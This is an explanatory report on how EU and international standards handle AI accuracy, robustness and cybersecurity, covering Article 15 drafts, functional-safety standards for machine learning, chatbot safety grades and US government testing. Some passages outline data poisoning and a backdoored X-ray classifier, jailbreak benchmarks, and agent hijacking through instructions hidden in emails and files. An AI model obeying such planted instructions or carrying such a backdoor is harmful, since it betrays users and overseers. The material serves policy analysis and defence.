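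This history makes it plausible that parts of EN 304 223 will become testable and then compulsory, but other precedents are less encouraging. The standard that became ISO/IEC 27001 began as a British code of practice in the 1990s, and it still covers how an organisation manages security without setting a security level for its products. Encryption modules have had security levels since 1994, but those came from a separate standard, not from a code of practice that gradually became stricter.

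The three rules for consumer products were also easy to turn into law because an inspector can check each one with a yes or no. An inspector could check a few provisions of EN 304 223 the same way, by seeing whether a company has published its hashes and its policy for reporting vulnerabilities, and whether it has recorded where its public data came from. Before an inspector could check the requirement to withstand adversarial attacks, a committee would have to agree on which attacks to use and how often the model may fail.

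## Why does the EU still lack a robustness standard for its AI Act?

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but it does not define that level. Lawmakers expected harmonised standards to supply the detail, and the European Commission requested them in May 2023. By early December 2026, CEN and CENELEC had finished one, on quality management. Their cybersecurity standard was still a draft, and their robustness project was four months old and had no public draft.

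### What Article 15 requires

The X-ray classifier counts as high-risk if medical-device law requires an outside body to check it before sale. The Act puts most duties on the provider, the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. Under Article 15, the provider has to meet requirements on three subjects:

- **Accuracy.** The system must be accurate enough for its purpose, and the instructions for use must state how accurate it is and by what measure.
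- **Robustness.** The system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether in the system itself or in its surroundings. If it keeps learning in use, the provider must limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into its training.
- **Cybersecurity.** The system must withstand attempts by outsiders to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

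The system must also perform consistently in all three respects throughout its life. A provider that breaks the rules for high-risk systems can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover.

Article 15 sets no numerical levels for accuracy or robustness. It requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for both, but doesn't say when these must exist or what levels they should set. A harmonised standard would give providers more certainty about compliance, because authorities presume that a system built to a cited standard meets whichever requirements of Articles 9 to 15 the standard covers. The Commission restates this presumption in its revised request to the standards bodies.

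### What the wording leaves open

Machine-learning researchers usually use "robustness" to mean resistance to both accidents and attacks. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) interpret the Act as covering accidental disruptions under robustness and deliberate ones under cybersecurity. Under this interpretation, an X-ray from an unfamiliar scanner is a robustness problem, while one with maliciously altered pixels is a cybersecurity problem. Testing a classifier against gradient attacks would therefore give a company no evidence about whether the classifier meets the Act's robustness requirement.

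Another difficulty is that the Act regulates AI systems, whereas most research tests models. A hospital's system might consist of a filter that rejects odd-looking images, a classifier, and a radiologist who checks the result. The filter may reject an altered X-ray that would fool the classifier, so testing the classifier alone can make the system look weaker than it is. It can also miss failures in other parts of the system, such as a filter that rejects good X-rays. The ISO/IEC 24029 series tests neural networks, so it covers only one part of what the Act regulates.

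The Act also doesn't define consistent performance. The pneumonia model trained in Guangzhou might do well there and worse abroad every year, which would make it consistent over time but not between places.

Article 15 gives no rule for trading one quality against another, though robust training often lowers ordinary accuracy. Suppose a company has to choose between two versions of its classifier, with these invented results:

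| | Correct without an attack | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | 95% | 45% |
| Version B | 90% | 70% |

Version A will misread fewer patients if attacks are rare, and version B will if they are common. The Act requires an appropriate level of both qualities, so a lawyer could defend either choice. The wording is also stricter about accidents than about attacks. A system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, but protective measures against attackers need only suit the circumstances and the risks. Read literally, "as possible" would oblige a company to make every available improvement in robustness, whatever the trade-offs, which is hard to reconcile with an "appropriate" level.

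Courts may eventually settle these points. Until then, the drafters of a standard have to choose an interpretation without being sure the European Commission will accept it. The Commission's *General FAQ* on the Act says the Commission reviews the substance of each published standard and cites it only if it accurately reflects the law.

### How the standards fell behind

When the European Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in May 2023, the Act was only a proposal. Its article on cybersecurity named data poisoning, adversarial examples and model flaws, and required measures to "prevent and control" attacks. By the time the Act became law in 2024, legislators had added model poisoning and attacks on confidentiality, and had also required measures to detect, respond to and resolve attacks. The Commission did not issue a request that matched the final law until June 2025.

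The joint committee, JTC 21, also couldn't adopt existing international standards as they were. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, calls for standards that address risks to people's health, safety and rights and set checkable requirements for products. Many international AI standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001, instead deal mainly with how an organisation manages its own risks.

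The standards were due in August 2025, but CEN and CENELEC postponed them to 2026, as Smith, who writes about AI standards and chairs an industry consortium, reported at the time. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Smith describes heated arguments among the hundreds of experts involved about working methods, participation and governance, and attributes them to a conflict between meeting the law's deadlines and getting the technical content right. The way the committees work remains contentious, and on 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman called for more openness about it in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

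In October 2025, the boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two main changes. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts, then pass them to the working groups for final comments. If a draft won enough support at the public enquiry, the boards would skip the formal vote that normally follows.

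Skipping the vote saves months, but the committee deals with comments from the enquiry only in the next version of the standard, which it starts preparing straight after publication. If a national body pointed out during the enquiry that a test was too weak, the first edition could still contain that test and could be the edition in force when the law starts to apply.

The Commission then proposed to delay the law's high-risk rules until standards and other support were in place, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). This would have spared companies from having to comply without guidance, but slow work by the standards committee could also have postponed the rules.

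Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. Recital 2 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, says compliance became more burdensome than expected because of both "the delayed preparation of standards" and member states' delays in setting up authorities and arrangements for checking products.

The EU delayed the duties for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, by 16 months to 2 December 2027, as Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. It delayed the duties for AI in products that already have their own safety laws by a year, to 2 August 2028. This group includes the X-ray classifier. The Commission can also limit some of the Act's requirements for these products where the older law protects people equally well.

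The Act mostly exempts high-risk systems already on sale when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Because of the postponement, a high-risk classifier launched in 2027 could stay in use for years without having to meet Article 15.

### The standard that is finished

CEN and CENELEC approved EN 18286, their first standard for the Act, in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, and published it in July. It sets requirements for a provider's quality management system, including how the provider controls its documents and development process. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, records that EN 18286 took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in Implementing Decision 2026/2274.

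EN 18286 gives companies a clearer way to comply with Article 17, which requires a quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says the standard "changes everything", but it is a management-system standard, so a company can follow it and still sell a fragile model. An auditor could use it to check that the maker of the X-ray classifier has a procedure for testing robustness, keeps the results and acts on them. The auditor would still need another document to decide whether 45% accuracy under attack is acceptable.

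In mid-October 2025, the public enquiry on EN 18286 was a few weeks away, and the Commission cited the standard a year later. If other drafts move at the same speed, each will take about a year to go from the start of its enquiry to having legal effect.

### What happened to the robustness draft

A single standard, prEN 18229-2, "Accuracy and robustness", was to cover both properties as Part 2 of a series called the AI trustworthiness framework. Work on it began on 15 May 2025, according to DIN's register of projects, and experts had a draft to comment on by the end of that year. Comments closed on 6 January 2026 and the next stage is dated 5 May, according to the Serbian standards institute's page for *AI trustworthiness framework* (ISS, 2025).

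On 4 August 2026, DIN added separate projects for robustness (prEN 18229-5) and accuracy (prEN 18229-4) to its *AI trustworthiness framework* register. Part 2, the old number for robustness, now seems to cover transparency. The *AI trustworthiness framework* page of StandICT.eu, an EU-funded project on standards, gives Part 2 the title "Transparency". DIN still lists it under its old title but describes its content as transparency, with a draft due in January 2027. Readers of that entry could easily expect a robustness draft in January, but the document will probably be about transparency.

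This is how the main standards stood in early December 2026:

| Subject | Article of the Act | Document | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286 | Published in July, cited in October |
| Logging | 12 | prEN 18229-1 | Public enquiry opened in May |
| Transparency | 13 | prEN 18229-2 | Draft due in January 2027 |
| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3 | Draft issued in September |
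| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 | Public enquiry opened in May |
| Accuracy | 15 | prEN 18229-4 | Registered in August |
| Robustness | 15 | prEN 18229-5 | Registered in August, no draft listed |

The registers contain no explanation for the split. One likely motive is speed, because a document on two subjects can't go forward until both are ready. Another likely motive is to match the Commission's request, which treats accuracy and robustness as separate items. The drafters may also have disagreed about robustness, but the registers contain no evidence of that. They probably won't have to start again, since they can reuse text from the joint draft.

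All these standards come from one committee and faced the same disputes and the same late request from the Commission. Logging was delayed too. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) entry shows that the logging draft went to enquiry in May 2026 instead of February 2025. But logging, human oversight and quality management have all moved ahead of robustness, so the committee's general troubles can't be the whole explanation. The subject itself is a more likely cause. An inspector can check whether a system has recorded the events a standard requires, but nobody has an equally simple check for robustness.

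Two facts complicate this explanation. Accuracy is far easier to measure than robustness, yet the standards work on it is just as late, perhaps only because the two subjects shared a draft. The cybersecurity draft reached its enquiry in May even though it covers adversarial examples, one of the hardest subjects. A committee can evidently finish a draft on a hard subject, at least if it leaves the hardest decisions to the provider.

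The robustness standard will almost certainly miss its target of late 2026. If it takes as long as EN 18286 did, its enquiry would have to start by about December 2026 for the Commission to cite it by 2 December 2027, when the duties for recruitment and credit scoring begin. For products such as the X-ray classifier, the enquiry could start as late as August 2027. Neither start date would leave a company time to change its model after reading the final text.

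The EU may therefore have a harmonised standard for attacks before it has one for accidents. That would be odd, because accidents are easier to test for. Their causes, such as new scanners or different patients, don't adapt to a model's defences as attackers do.

### What the cybersecurity draft covers

The CEN/CENELEC draft on cybersecurity, prEN 18282, follows Article 15 closely. It covers the same five kinds of problem (data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws) and sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each one. It also has a short clause on threats to generative models, including large language models. The draft covers only AI-specific security problems and leaves ordinary computer security to other standards.

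For the X-ray classifier with the hidden backdoor, the five kinds of measure might look like this:

- **Prevent:** the company compares the downloaded images with the original publisher's files.
- **Detect:** it groups the training images by how the model responds to them and looks for a suspicious cluster.
- **Respond:** it stops supplying the model and warns the hospital.
- **Resolve:** it removes the poisoned images and trains the model again.
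- **Control:** the hospital has a radiologist read every X-ray, so that a wrong label does less damage.

These examples are illustrations rather than the draft's own list. Organising the measures this way still improves on asking a company to "withstand" attacks, because it makes the company plan for what happens if a defence fails.

Before choosing measures, the provider describes the system's circumstances, identifies its weak points and the threats to it, and decides which risks are relevant and which it can accept. The provider then tests the system. The draft has separate clauses on tests for poisoning, adversarial examples, leaks of confidential information and model exploitation, and another on red teaming. Its clause on adversarial testing rightly covers which attacks are relevant, how to design and run the tests, and how much to assume the attacker knows.

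The draft, prEN 18282, has no normative references (other documents that a user must follow to comply), so a provider can claim to follow it without using the ISO/IEC 24029 series or any other published test method. It has about 12 pages on measures, about three on tests, and less than one on acceptance criteria, which determine whether a test result is good enough. Less than a page is too short to set separate levels for medical devices, recruitment and credit scoring under each kind of attack, so the criteria are almost certainly general.

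The enquiry opened in May 2026, and CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have announced a result. If the draft passes and the boards skip the formal vote, complaints about weak acceptance criteria would have to wait for the second edition.

### Objective criteria and justified alternatives

According to its scope, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal. A criterion is objective if two competent assessors would reach the same answer from the same evidence. An example would be whether a classifier still reads 85 of 100 X-rays correctly under four specified attacks. A requirement that the provider take proportionate steps against adversarial examples would not be objective, because one assessor might accept a limit on queries while another insisted on adversarial training.

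The draft's introduction also sets out four principles for interpreting the document. Under Principle 3, a provider may replace a technique that is "not reasonably attainable" with another measure if it can justify the choice in the technical documentation. Under Principle 4, the document is meant to provide proportionate protection in line with the state of the art, not a guarantee against every attack.

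Principle 3 lets a provider change the technique, but objective criteria could still apply to the result. If the company finds adversarial training too expensive and uses an input filter instead, an assessor could attack the filtered system and apply the same pass mark. The freedom to choose a technique is useful because defences change quickly and many published ones have failed. A standard that required one technique might soon force companies to use something that no longer worked.

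But Principle 3 requires only a justification, not a replacement that works as well as the original technique, and it doesn't explain what "reasonably attainable" means. Adversarial training can take about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training. One company might call that unattainable, while a richer competitor with the same product pays for it. Both could comply, even though an attacker could fool the first company's classifier far more often.

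The legal presumption makes this more serious. A company that departs from a harmonised standard normally has to show that its own approach meets the law, but Principle 3 allows some departures within the standard itself. If the Commission cited the text unchanged, a company could replace a difficult measure with an easier one, write a justification, and still argue that authorities should presume its system complies. An authority could challenge the justification, but for most of the high-risk uses on the Act's list, providers do their own conformity assessments. An outside body often wouldn't see a recruitment program's documentation before sale, though it would see the X-ray classifier's.

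Most of the problem would go away if the standard were changed slightly to allow any alternative that passes the same test as the measure it replaces, under the same threat model. If no suitable test exists, the provider could record that and the remaining risk, and an outside assessor could review the decision. The Commission could also cite the standard with a restriction, so that the presumption doesn't cover alternatives without test results.

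### One general standard or several specific ones

Tamponi and colleagues doubt that any general standard can fill in Article 15 by itself. The right test depends, they argue, on the use, the data and the type of model. A program that ranks job applicants differs from the X-ray classifier in all three:

| | X-ray classifier | Program that ranks job applicants |
|---|---|---|
| **Use:** which failure matters most | Missing a case of pneumonia | Rejecting a qualified applicant |
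| **Data:** what changes by accident | Scanner, contrast, position of the patient | Layout, wording, language |
| **Model:** which attack fits | Gradient attacks on a neural network | Rewording; gradient attacks are of little use if the program relies on decision trees |

A general standard can require both companies to test relevant changes, but listing those changes would make it enormous, and without a list each company will choose its own. Tamponi and colleagues point out that, according to the Commission's request, standards should offer a range of technical options for providers to assess against the system's purpose. The planned standards were still too general to do this. The researchers' layered scheme is meant to fill that gap with specific documents for particular fields.

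The joint draft on accuracy and robustness seemed to be heading partly in this direction. Its scope included general requirements and "a method to contextualize those" for particular fields and applications. StandICT.eu says the new accuracy part covers terms, concepts, requirements and guidance and isn't specific to any sector, but doesn't mention the method. The drafters may have dropped it, or the description may just be shorter.

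There is still a good case for general standards. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers eight areas, from biometrics to the courts, and its product rules add lifts, toys and medical devices. The same experts would have to write many of the specific standards, and after more than three years they haven't finished the general one. Companies in each field would have no standard to follow until the experts had written theirs. A small company that sold one model for several uses might also have to pay for separate tests for each.

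Some rules apply in every field, too, whether the input is an X-ray or a CV. A general standard could require every provider to state its threat model, to count an input as failed if any attack works on it, and to compare the threshold with the upper limit on the failure rate instead of the measured rate. Together, these rules would close several loopholes in the ISO/IEC draft on statistical methods.

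The two approaches overlap, because Tamponi and colleagues also want a general layer. It is probably best to publish a strict general standard first and then add levels for a few fields where failures do the most harm. Medical imaging would be a sensible start, because outside bodies already assess the products and hospitals can supply new test images. A vague general standard with no specific ones beneath it would be the worst outcome, because companies would get the legal presumption without giving patients much protection.

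### What companies use in the meantime

Until the harmonised standards arrive, providers working on robustness can use a guide of practical recommendations from Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA. The guide isn't legally binding, and following it doesn't create a presumption of conformity. It also needs updating, because it refers readers to prEN 18229-2, "Accuracy and Robustness", as a particularly important draft, and that number now appears to belong to transparency. AESIA already planned to revise the guide once the EU had amended the Act.

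The Commission is preparing its own guidelines in case the standards aren't ready by the 2027 deadline, according to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*. Guidelines would show companies how the Commission interprets Article 15, which could settle some of the ambiguities, but they don't carry a presumption of conformity either. To provide that presumption, the Commission would have to adopt common specifications, which are technical rules the Act allows it to write when standards are late or inadequate. It would then have to make the decisions about attacks and levels that the committee has not yet made.

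Where no harmonised standard exists, a provider has to describe in its technical documentation how it meets each requirement and which other standards it has used. The company with the X-ray classifier could use the ISO/IEC 24029 series to plan its robustness tests, ETSI's baseline to record where its data came from, and the draft prEN 18282 to organise its defences. It would still have to choose the attacks and pass marks itself, and explain them to the outside body that assesses the product.

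A developer can't add adversarial training to a finished model, so one that wants to sell a new classifier in August 2028 may have to decide in 2027 whether to use it, before knowing what the standard will require.

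## What do safety standards ask of machine learning in vehicles and in general-purpose models?

Engineers who design emergency stops for machines or brakes for cars have worked to numerical safety targets for decades. When they add a learned model to one of these products, it has to meet the existing targets. Companies that make large language models have no such targets, although the EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable ones to attack their own models and record the results.

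### One dangerous failure in a million hours

The best-known targets come from IEC 61508, a general standard on functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly. Suppose a factory robot has to stop when somebody walks into its work area. Stopping the robot is a safety function. Engineers estimate how badly the robot could injure someone and how often people come near it, then choose one of four safety integrity levels. For a function that works continuously, each level limits the rate of dangerous failures:

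| Integrity level | Dangerous failures must be rarer than | Failure-free testing needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 hours (34 years) |
| 2 | 1 in a million hours | 3 million hours (340 years) |
| 3 | 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million hours (3,400 years) |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million hours (34,000 years) |

The last column is a calculation, not part of the standard. It applies the rule of three to hours of use and assumes that dangerous failures happen at a constant rate. A company could reach the level 2 figure by running 1,000 robots day and night for 125 days without a dangerous failure. If one robot failed dangerously, the company would need about 4.7 million hours in total to support the same claim. If it changed the software, it would have to start again.

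Showing through driving tests alone that self-driving cars are safe would also take years. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they kill people no more often than American drivers did. A fleet of 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

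Engineers therefore rarely rely on testing alone. Hardware wears out at rates they know from experience, so they can calculate how often a circuit will fail and add a second one if that is too often. Software fails because of programming mistakes, which are present from the first day and cause a failure whenever certain conditions occur. Engineers call these systematic failures. IEC 61508 deals with such mistakes mainly by requiring programmers to write a specification, trace each test to a requirement and review the code, with stricter methods at higher levels. The number for level 2 limits how often hardware may fail, but for software the level mostly determines how carefully people have to work.

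### When nobody wrote the specification

Machine learning doesn't fit this arrangement, because the developers of a learned model have no full specification to check it against. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, explains the difficulty and suggests ways around it. According to the report, mature safety standards don't deal with AI, and some forbid it. The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

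Suppose a camera model tells a factory robot when to stop. Its training images take the place of a specification, so an inspector has no written rule to check for how it should respond to a crouching worker. In ordinary software, engineers try to design each safety measure so that they can test it without disturbing the others. This is hard to do with a trained model. If the model overlooks people in yellow jackets, the developers can add pictures of them to the training data, but retraining may make the model worse at noticing people who crouch. Testing is also weaker, because the structure of a network doesn't correspond to the structure of the problem, and the factory may change after testing.

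TR 5469 sorts uses of AI by how much influence they have on safety. The examples from the robot's work area are illustrations:

| Usage level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety system and can make its decisions | Decides when the robot stops |
| A2 | Works inside the safety system without making its decisions | Checks whether a safety sensor is wearing out |
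| B1 | Helps only in development, but can make decisions about the function | Writes part of the stopping software |
| B2 | Helps only in development, without making such decisions | Suggests tests to an engineer |
| C | Works outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | Plans routes that keep the robot away from people |
| D | Works outside it, with enough separation to have no effect on it | Counts finished parts on another computer |

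The report also divides the technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. They are not enough for Class II, but developers can fill the gaps with extra methods. For Class III, nobody knows a sufficient set of methods. One product can contain several classes. For example, the code that runs a neural network may belong to Class I while the network itself belongs to Class II or III. At levels A1 to C, the report's example scheme has no accepted route for Class III, and models are expected to stop learning before use.

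For Class II, developers choose the properties they need at each of three stages: collecting data, learning from it and producing outputs. They then pick methods and acceptance criteria for each property and argue that together these keep risk within the general limit. This is a sensible way to organise an argument, but the hard part is still showing, for example, that a test on images supports a claim about injuries per hour.

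The easiest way to meet the limit is to keep the model out of the safety function. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes an AI system that helps operators understand a leak. The paper places it at level D because a separate, conventional system shuts the plant down in an emergency, so an error by the model does not disable the shutdown.

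Level D may be too lenient, though, because TR 5469 puts an AI technique at level C if it changes how often the safety system has to act. If operators trust a reassuring forecast and wait, the emergency shutdown may have to act more often, even with separate wiring.

TR 5469 covers accidents and also attacks, such as stickers placed on real objects to fool a model. It tells developers to work out how an attack would affect safety before deciding how much protection to add. In some cases, it allows them to add none if the only possible victims are the attackers themselves. That exception might suit a machine that one person uses alone, but hardly ever a car, because other people are around it. The report does not specify how strong an attack a model must withstand.

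TR 5469 sets no requirements because it is a technical report, so the ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI is writing a successor, TS 22440. According to a proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, industries find it hard to adopt AI in safety-critical systems because comprehensive requirements are lacking. DIN's register lists Part 1 as requirements for use alongside existing safety standards and Part 2 as guidance. Part 3 will give examples. Comments on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, and the hydrogen paper still described TS 22440 as a committee draft in October.

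### How many stop signs may a car miss?

Carmakers have made more progress. They already use ISO 26262, the automotive version of IEC 61508, for faults such as a broken circuit or a programming error. ISO 21448 covers weaknesses that can cause harm when nothing is broken, such as a camera missing a pedestrian because it isn't good enough in the dark. ISO/PAS 8800 adds to these two standards. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that engineers set safety requirements for the vehicle, pass the relevant ones to the AI system, and apply ISO/PAS 8800 to that system and its models.

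ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), the full title of ISO/PAS 8800, is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It concentrates on machine learning. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through an example for BSI, in which a camera system has to find stop signs. The requirements pass through four steps:

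1. **The car.** Engineers set the number of stop signs that the car may miss in 1,000 miles.
2. **The component.** It must detect a stop sign in 95% of video frames once the sign is within 80 metres, and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position. Where there is no stop sign, it must report none in more than 99% of frames.
3. **The model.** Its mean average precision must be at least 0.90. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many signs the model finds, how many of its reports are right and how well it locates them.
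4. **The conditions.** It must keep that score through set ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness, damage to the sign and objects in front of it.

ISO/PAS 8800 requires pass and fail criteria for every test of an AI component, which is much closer to a pass mark than anything in the ISO/IEC 24029 series. If the model meets its requirements only in some conditions, its developers must tell the engineers responsible for the whole car, who could then, for example, stop the car from driving itself in thick fog. A hospital that buys an X-ray classifier would benefit from the same kind of warning.

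Translating a safety requirement for the car into one for its sign detector can still go wrong. A car approaching a sign at 30 miles an hour covers the last 80 metres in about six seconds, and a camera running at 30 frames a second takes about 180 pictures of the sign in that time. A detector that missed nine of those pictures for every sign would score 95% and be usable. A detector that found 19 out of 20 signs in every frame and never detected the twentieth would also score 95%, but it would completely miss five of the 100 signs a car might meet in 1,000 miles. In Hawkins, the system's designers decide how many detections per sign the car needs, and a developer should test that number for each sign separately.

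False alarms lead to the same difficulty. An error rate of 1% per frame would produce one about every three seconds. The designers could make the car wait for six reports in a row before reacting. If errors were independent, six false reports in a row would occur less than once in nine million hours, comfortably within the limit for integrity level 2. But the errors are not independent, because a red advertising board looks much the same in all six frames, and a model that misreads it once will probably misread it six times.

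Test conditions multiply quickly. Hawkins lists three or four settings for each of six features, giving 1,728 combinations. With 43 classes of sign, there would be about 74,000 cases, more than the roughly 52,000 images in the original collection, though some combinations can't occur. The developers fill gaps with artificial rain, fog and glare. For the final check, people who didn't build the model assemble separate data that includes hard cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog at dusk. The chosen model keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze setting of 0.5, but a developer would still have to show how thick a real fog that setting represents.

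These tests address accidents, while carmakers deal with attackers mainly through a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, which covers how a company manages cybersecurity. As in the AI Act, this split means neither set of experts is clearly responsible for a model's resistance to attack.

ISO now lists its specification as due for revision. On 7 October 2026 it registered two full International Standards to follow the specification: *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, on general requirements. Later parts are to cover particular methods such as machine learning, so the part most relevant to robustness will come after these two. A separate project, DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, began in June 2026. It is planned as a technical report, so it will probably describe measures without setting required levels.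 ISO is also revising ISO 26262.

The rail industry is being more cautious. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), a draft amendment to the standard for railway software, adds guidance on machine learning but does not change the main technical requirements. It went out for public enquiry in April 2026.

### The AI Act's duty to attack the model

A car's detector does one job in a limited set of places, while a general-purpose model might write a poem, advise a patient and run a company's payments. Nolte and colleagues point out that the robustness rules in Article 15 of the AI Act apply only to high-risk systems. The most capable general-purpose models come under Article 55, which covers models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

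Under Article 55, the provider must evaluate such a model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes documented adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do something harmful. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The article doesn't specify which attacks to try, how long to try them or what result is good enough, and no harmonised European standard does either.

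The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI was published in July 2025. Providers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act until a harmonised standard exists. Its safety and security chapter names four risks that every signatory must examine: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; help with cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

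For each risk, the company defines measurable levels, usually based on what the model can do. At one level, for example, a model might give a biology student substantial help in making a known pathogen. The company states in advance which levels it would accept and leaves a safety margin for errors in its tests. Before release, it tests the model, normally with help from independent evaluators, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company must add protection, hold back the model, or withdraw it.

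The Code therefore requires companies to commit themselves before they see the results, which Article 55 alone does not. But each company still sets its own levels, so two companies could set different levels for biological weapons and both follow the Code.

Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission's powers to enforce it began on 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, run its own tests on a model and require a provider to reduce a risk. The Commission can also order a provider to withdraw a model or impose fines as high as those for high-risk systems. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

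For a company that has signed the Code, the AI Office mainly checks whether it keeps its commitments. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show compliance another way. The AI Office's powers are easiest to use against a company that skipped a test or withheld its results. If a company has tested its model and accepted a high risk, the AI Office has to argue that the company's judgement was wrong, without a numerical limit to cite.

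### A grade for chatbots

MLCommons, an industry and research consortium known for benchmarks of computer speed, has tried to measure chatbot safety. Its AILuminate benchmark, released in December 2024, sends a chatbot prompts in 12 categories of hazard, from violent crime and self-harm to bad medical or legal advice. Developers can practise on half of the 24,000 English prompts, and MLCommons keeps the other half secret so that nobody can train a model on the test. A panel of other language models checks whether each answer breaks the benchmark's rules.

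MLCommons gives each system one of five grades based on its share of bad answers. To get the top grade, "Excellent", a system must give bad answers less than 0.1% of the time. The other grades depend on a comparison with small, freely available models. A "Good" system gives roughly as many bad answers as those models, and a "Poor" one gives more than three times as many. No system in the first round was "Excellent". Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models were "Very Good", OpenAI's GPT-4o was "Good" and OLMo, an open research model, was "Poor". These models are all old now, so the grades are weak evidence about current products.

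The hidden prompts make cheating harder, and a buyer can understand the grades. But a limit of 0.1% allows fewer than 12 bad answers in 12,000, so the judges must be very accurate. If they wrongly marked 1% of harmless answers as bad, a perfect chatbot would appear to give 120 bad answers. The grade also covers only single replies to awkward questions, not long conversations or people who rewrite a question until the chatbot gives a bad answer.

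In October 2025, MLCommons released an early version of a second benchmark, which repeats the hazardous prompts with common jailbreak techniques added. It measures how far a model's safety score falls under attack, which averaged about 20 percentage points for the text models tested. The benchmark applies the same known techniques to every model, so a model's score under these attacks is only an upper bound on its safety under attack.

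### What the US government tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, works on agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email and online banking. In January 2025, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute, it published a test of agent hijacking, a form of indirect prompt injection. The researchers gave an agent ordinary tasks and hid malicious instructions in the emails and files it had to read. The strongest attack already in the test suite succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 81% for a new attack that specialists had developed for that agent.

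They also repeated each attack 25 times, because an agent's answers vary. The average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If every attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, almost every attack would have worked by then, since the chance of the agent resisting 25 times in a row would be 0.43²⁵, less than one in a billion. The agent must have resisted some attacks nearly every time and others hardly ever, which a single failure rate does not show.

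CAISI asked companies and researchers for advice on securing AI agents in January 2026, and the next month it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative. The initiative supports industry-led standards, open protocols for connecting agents, and research on agent security and identity. At launch, CAISI did not set a limit on how often attempts to hijack an agent may succeed.

Congress is considering firmer rules. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three proposals, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones:

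| Proposal | Who evaluates the models | What standard they must meet |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standard |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Safety standards set by the government |

The SAFE AI Act would come closest to setting a required level, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, and someone would have to write the standards in that time. The European committee has already spent more than three years on a narrower task. Hashim and colleagues also report that a White House group has told developers of frontier models to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Those auditors will have to use their own standards if none has been agreed.

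### Could a language model have a failure target?

It is tempting to borrow the engineers' solution and allow a language model, say, one dangerous failure in a million uses. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) takes a step in that direction. It proposes measuring how often an agent takes an unsafe action, whether it waits for confirmation and whether a person can interrupt it, and suggests that such figures could support a functional-safety analysis. A target would need two more things, a definition of failure and a unit of use, and each obvious unit has a drawback:

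| Unit | Possible failure | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | Dangerous advice | The same dose may be right for one reader and fatal for another |
| One conversation | Harmful instructions spread over several replies | A conversation can last one minute or one month |
| One hour of work | Any serious accident | Thousands of copies can work at once, at very different speeds |
| One action by an agent | A payment nobody approved | Losing €5 counts the same as losing €5 million |
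| One attack | A successful hijacking | The attacker chooses the attack and can try again |

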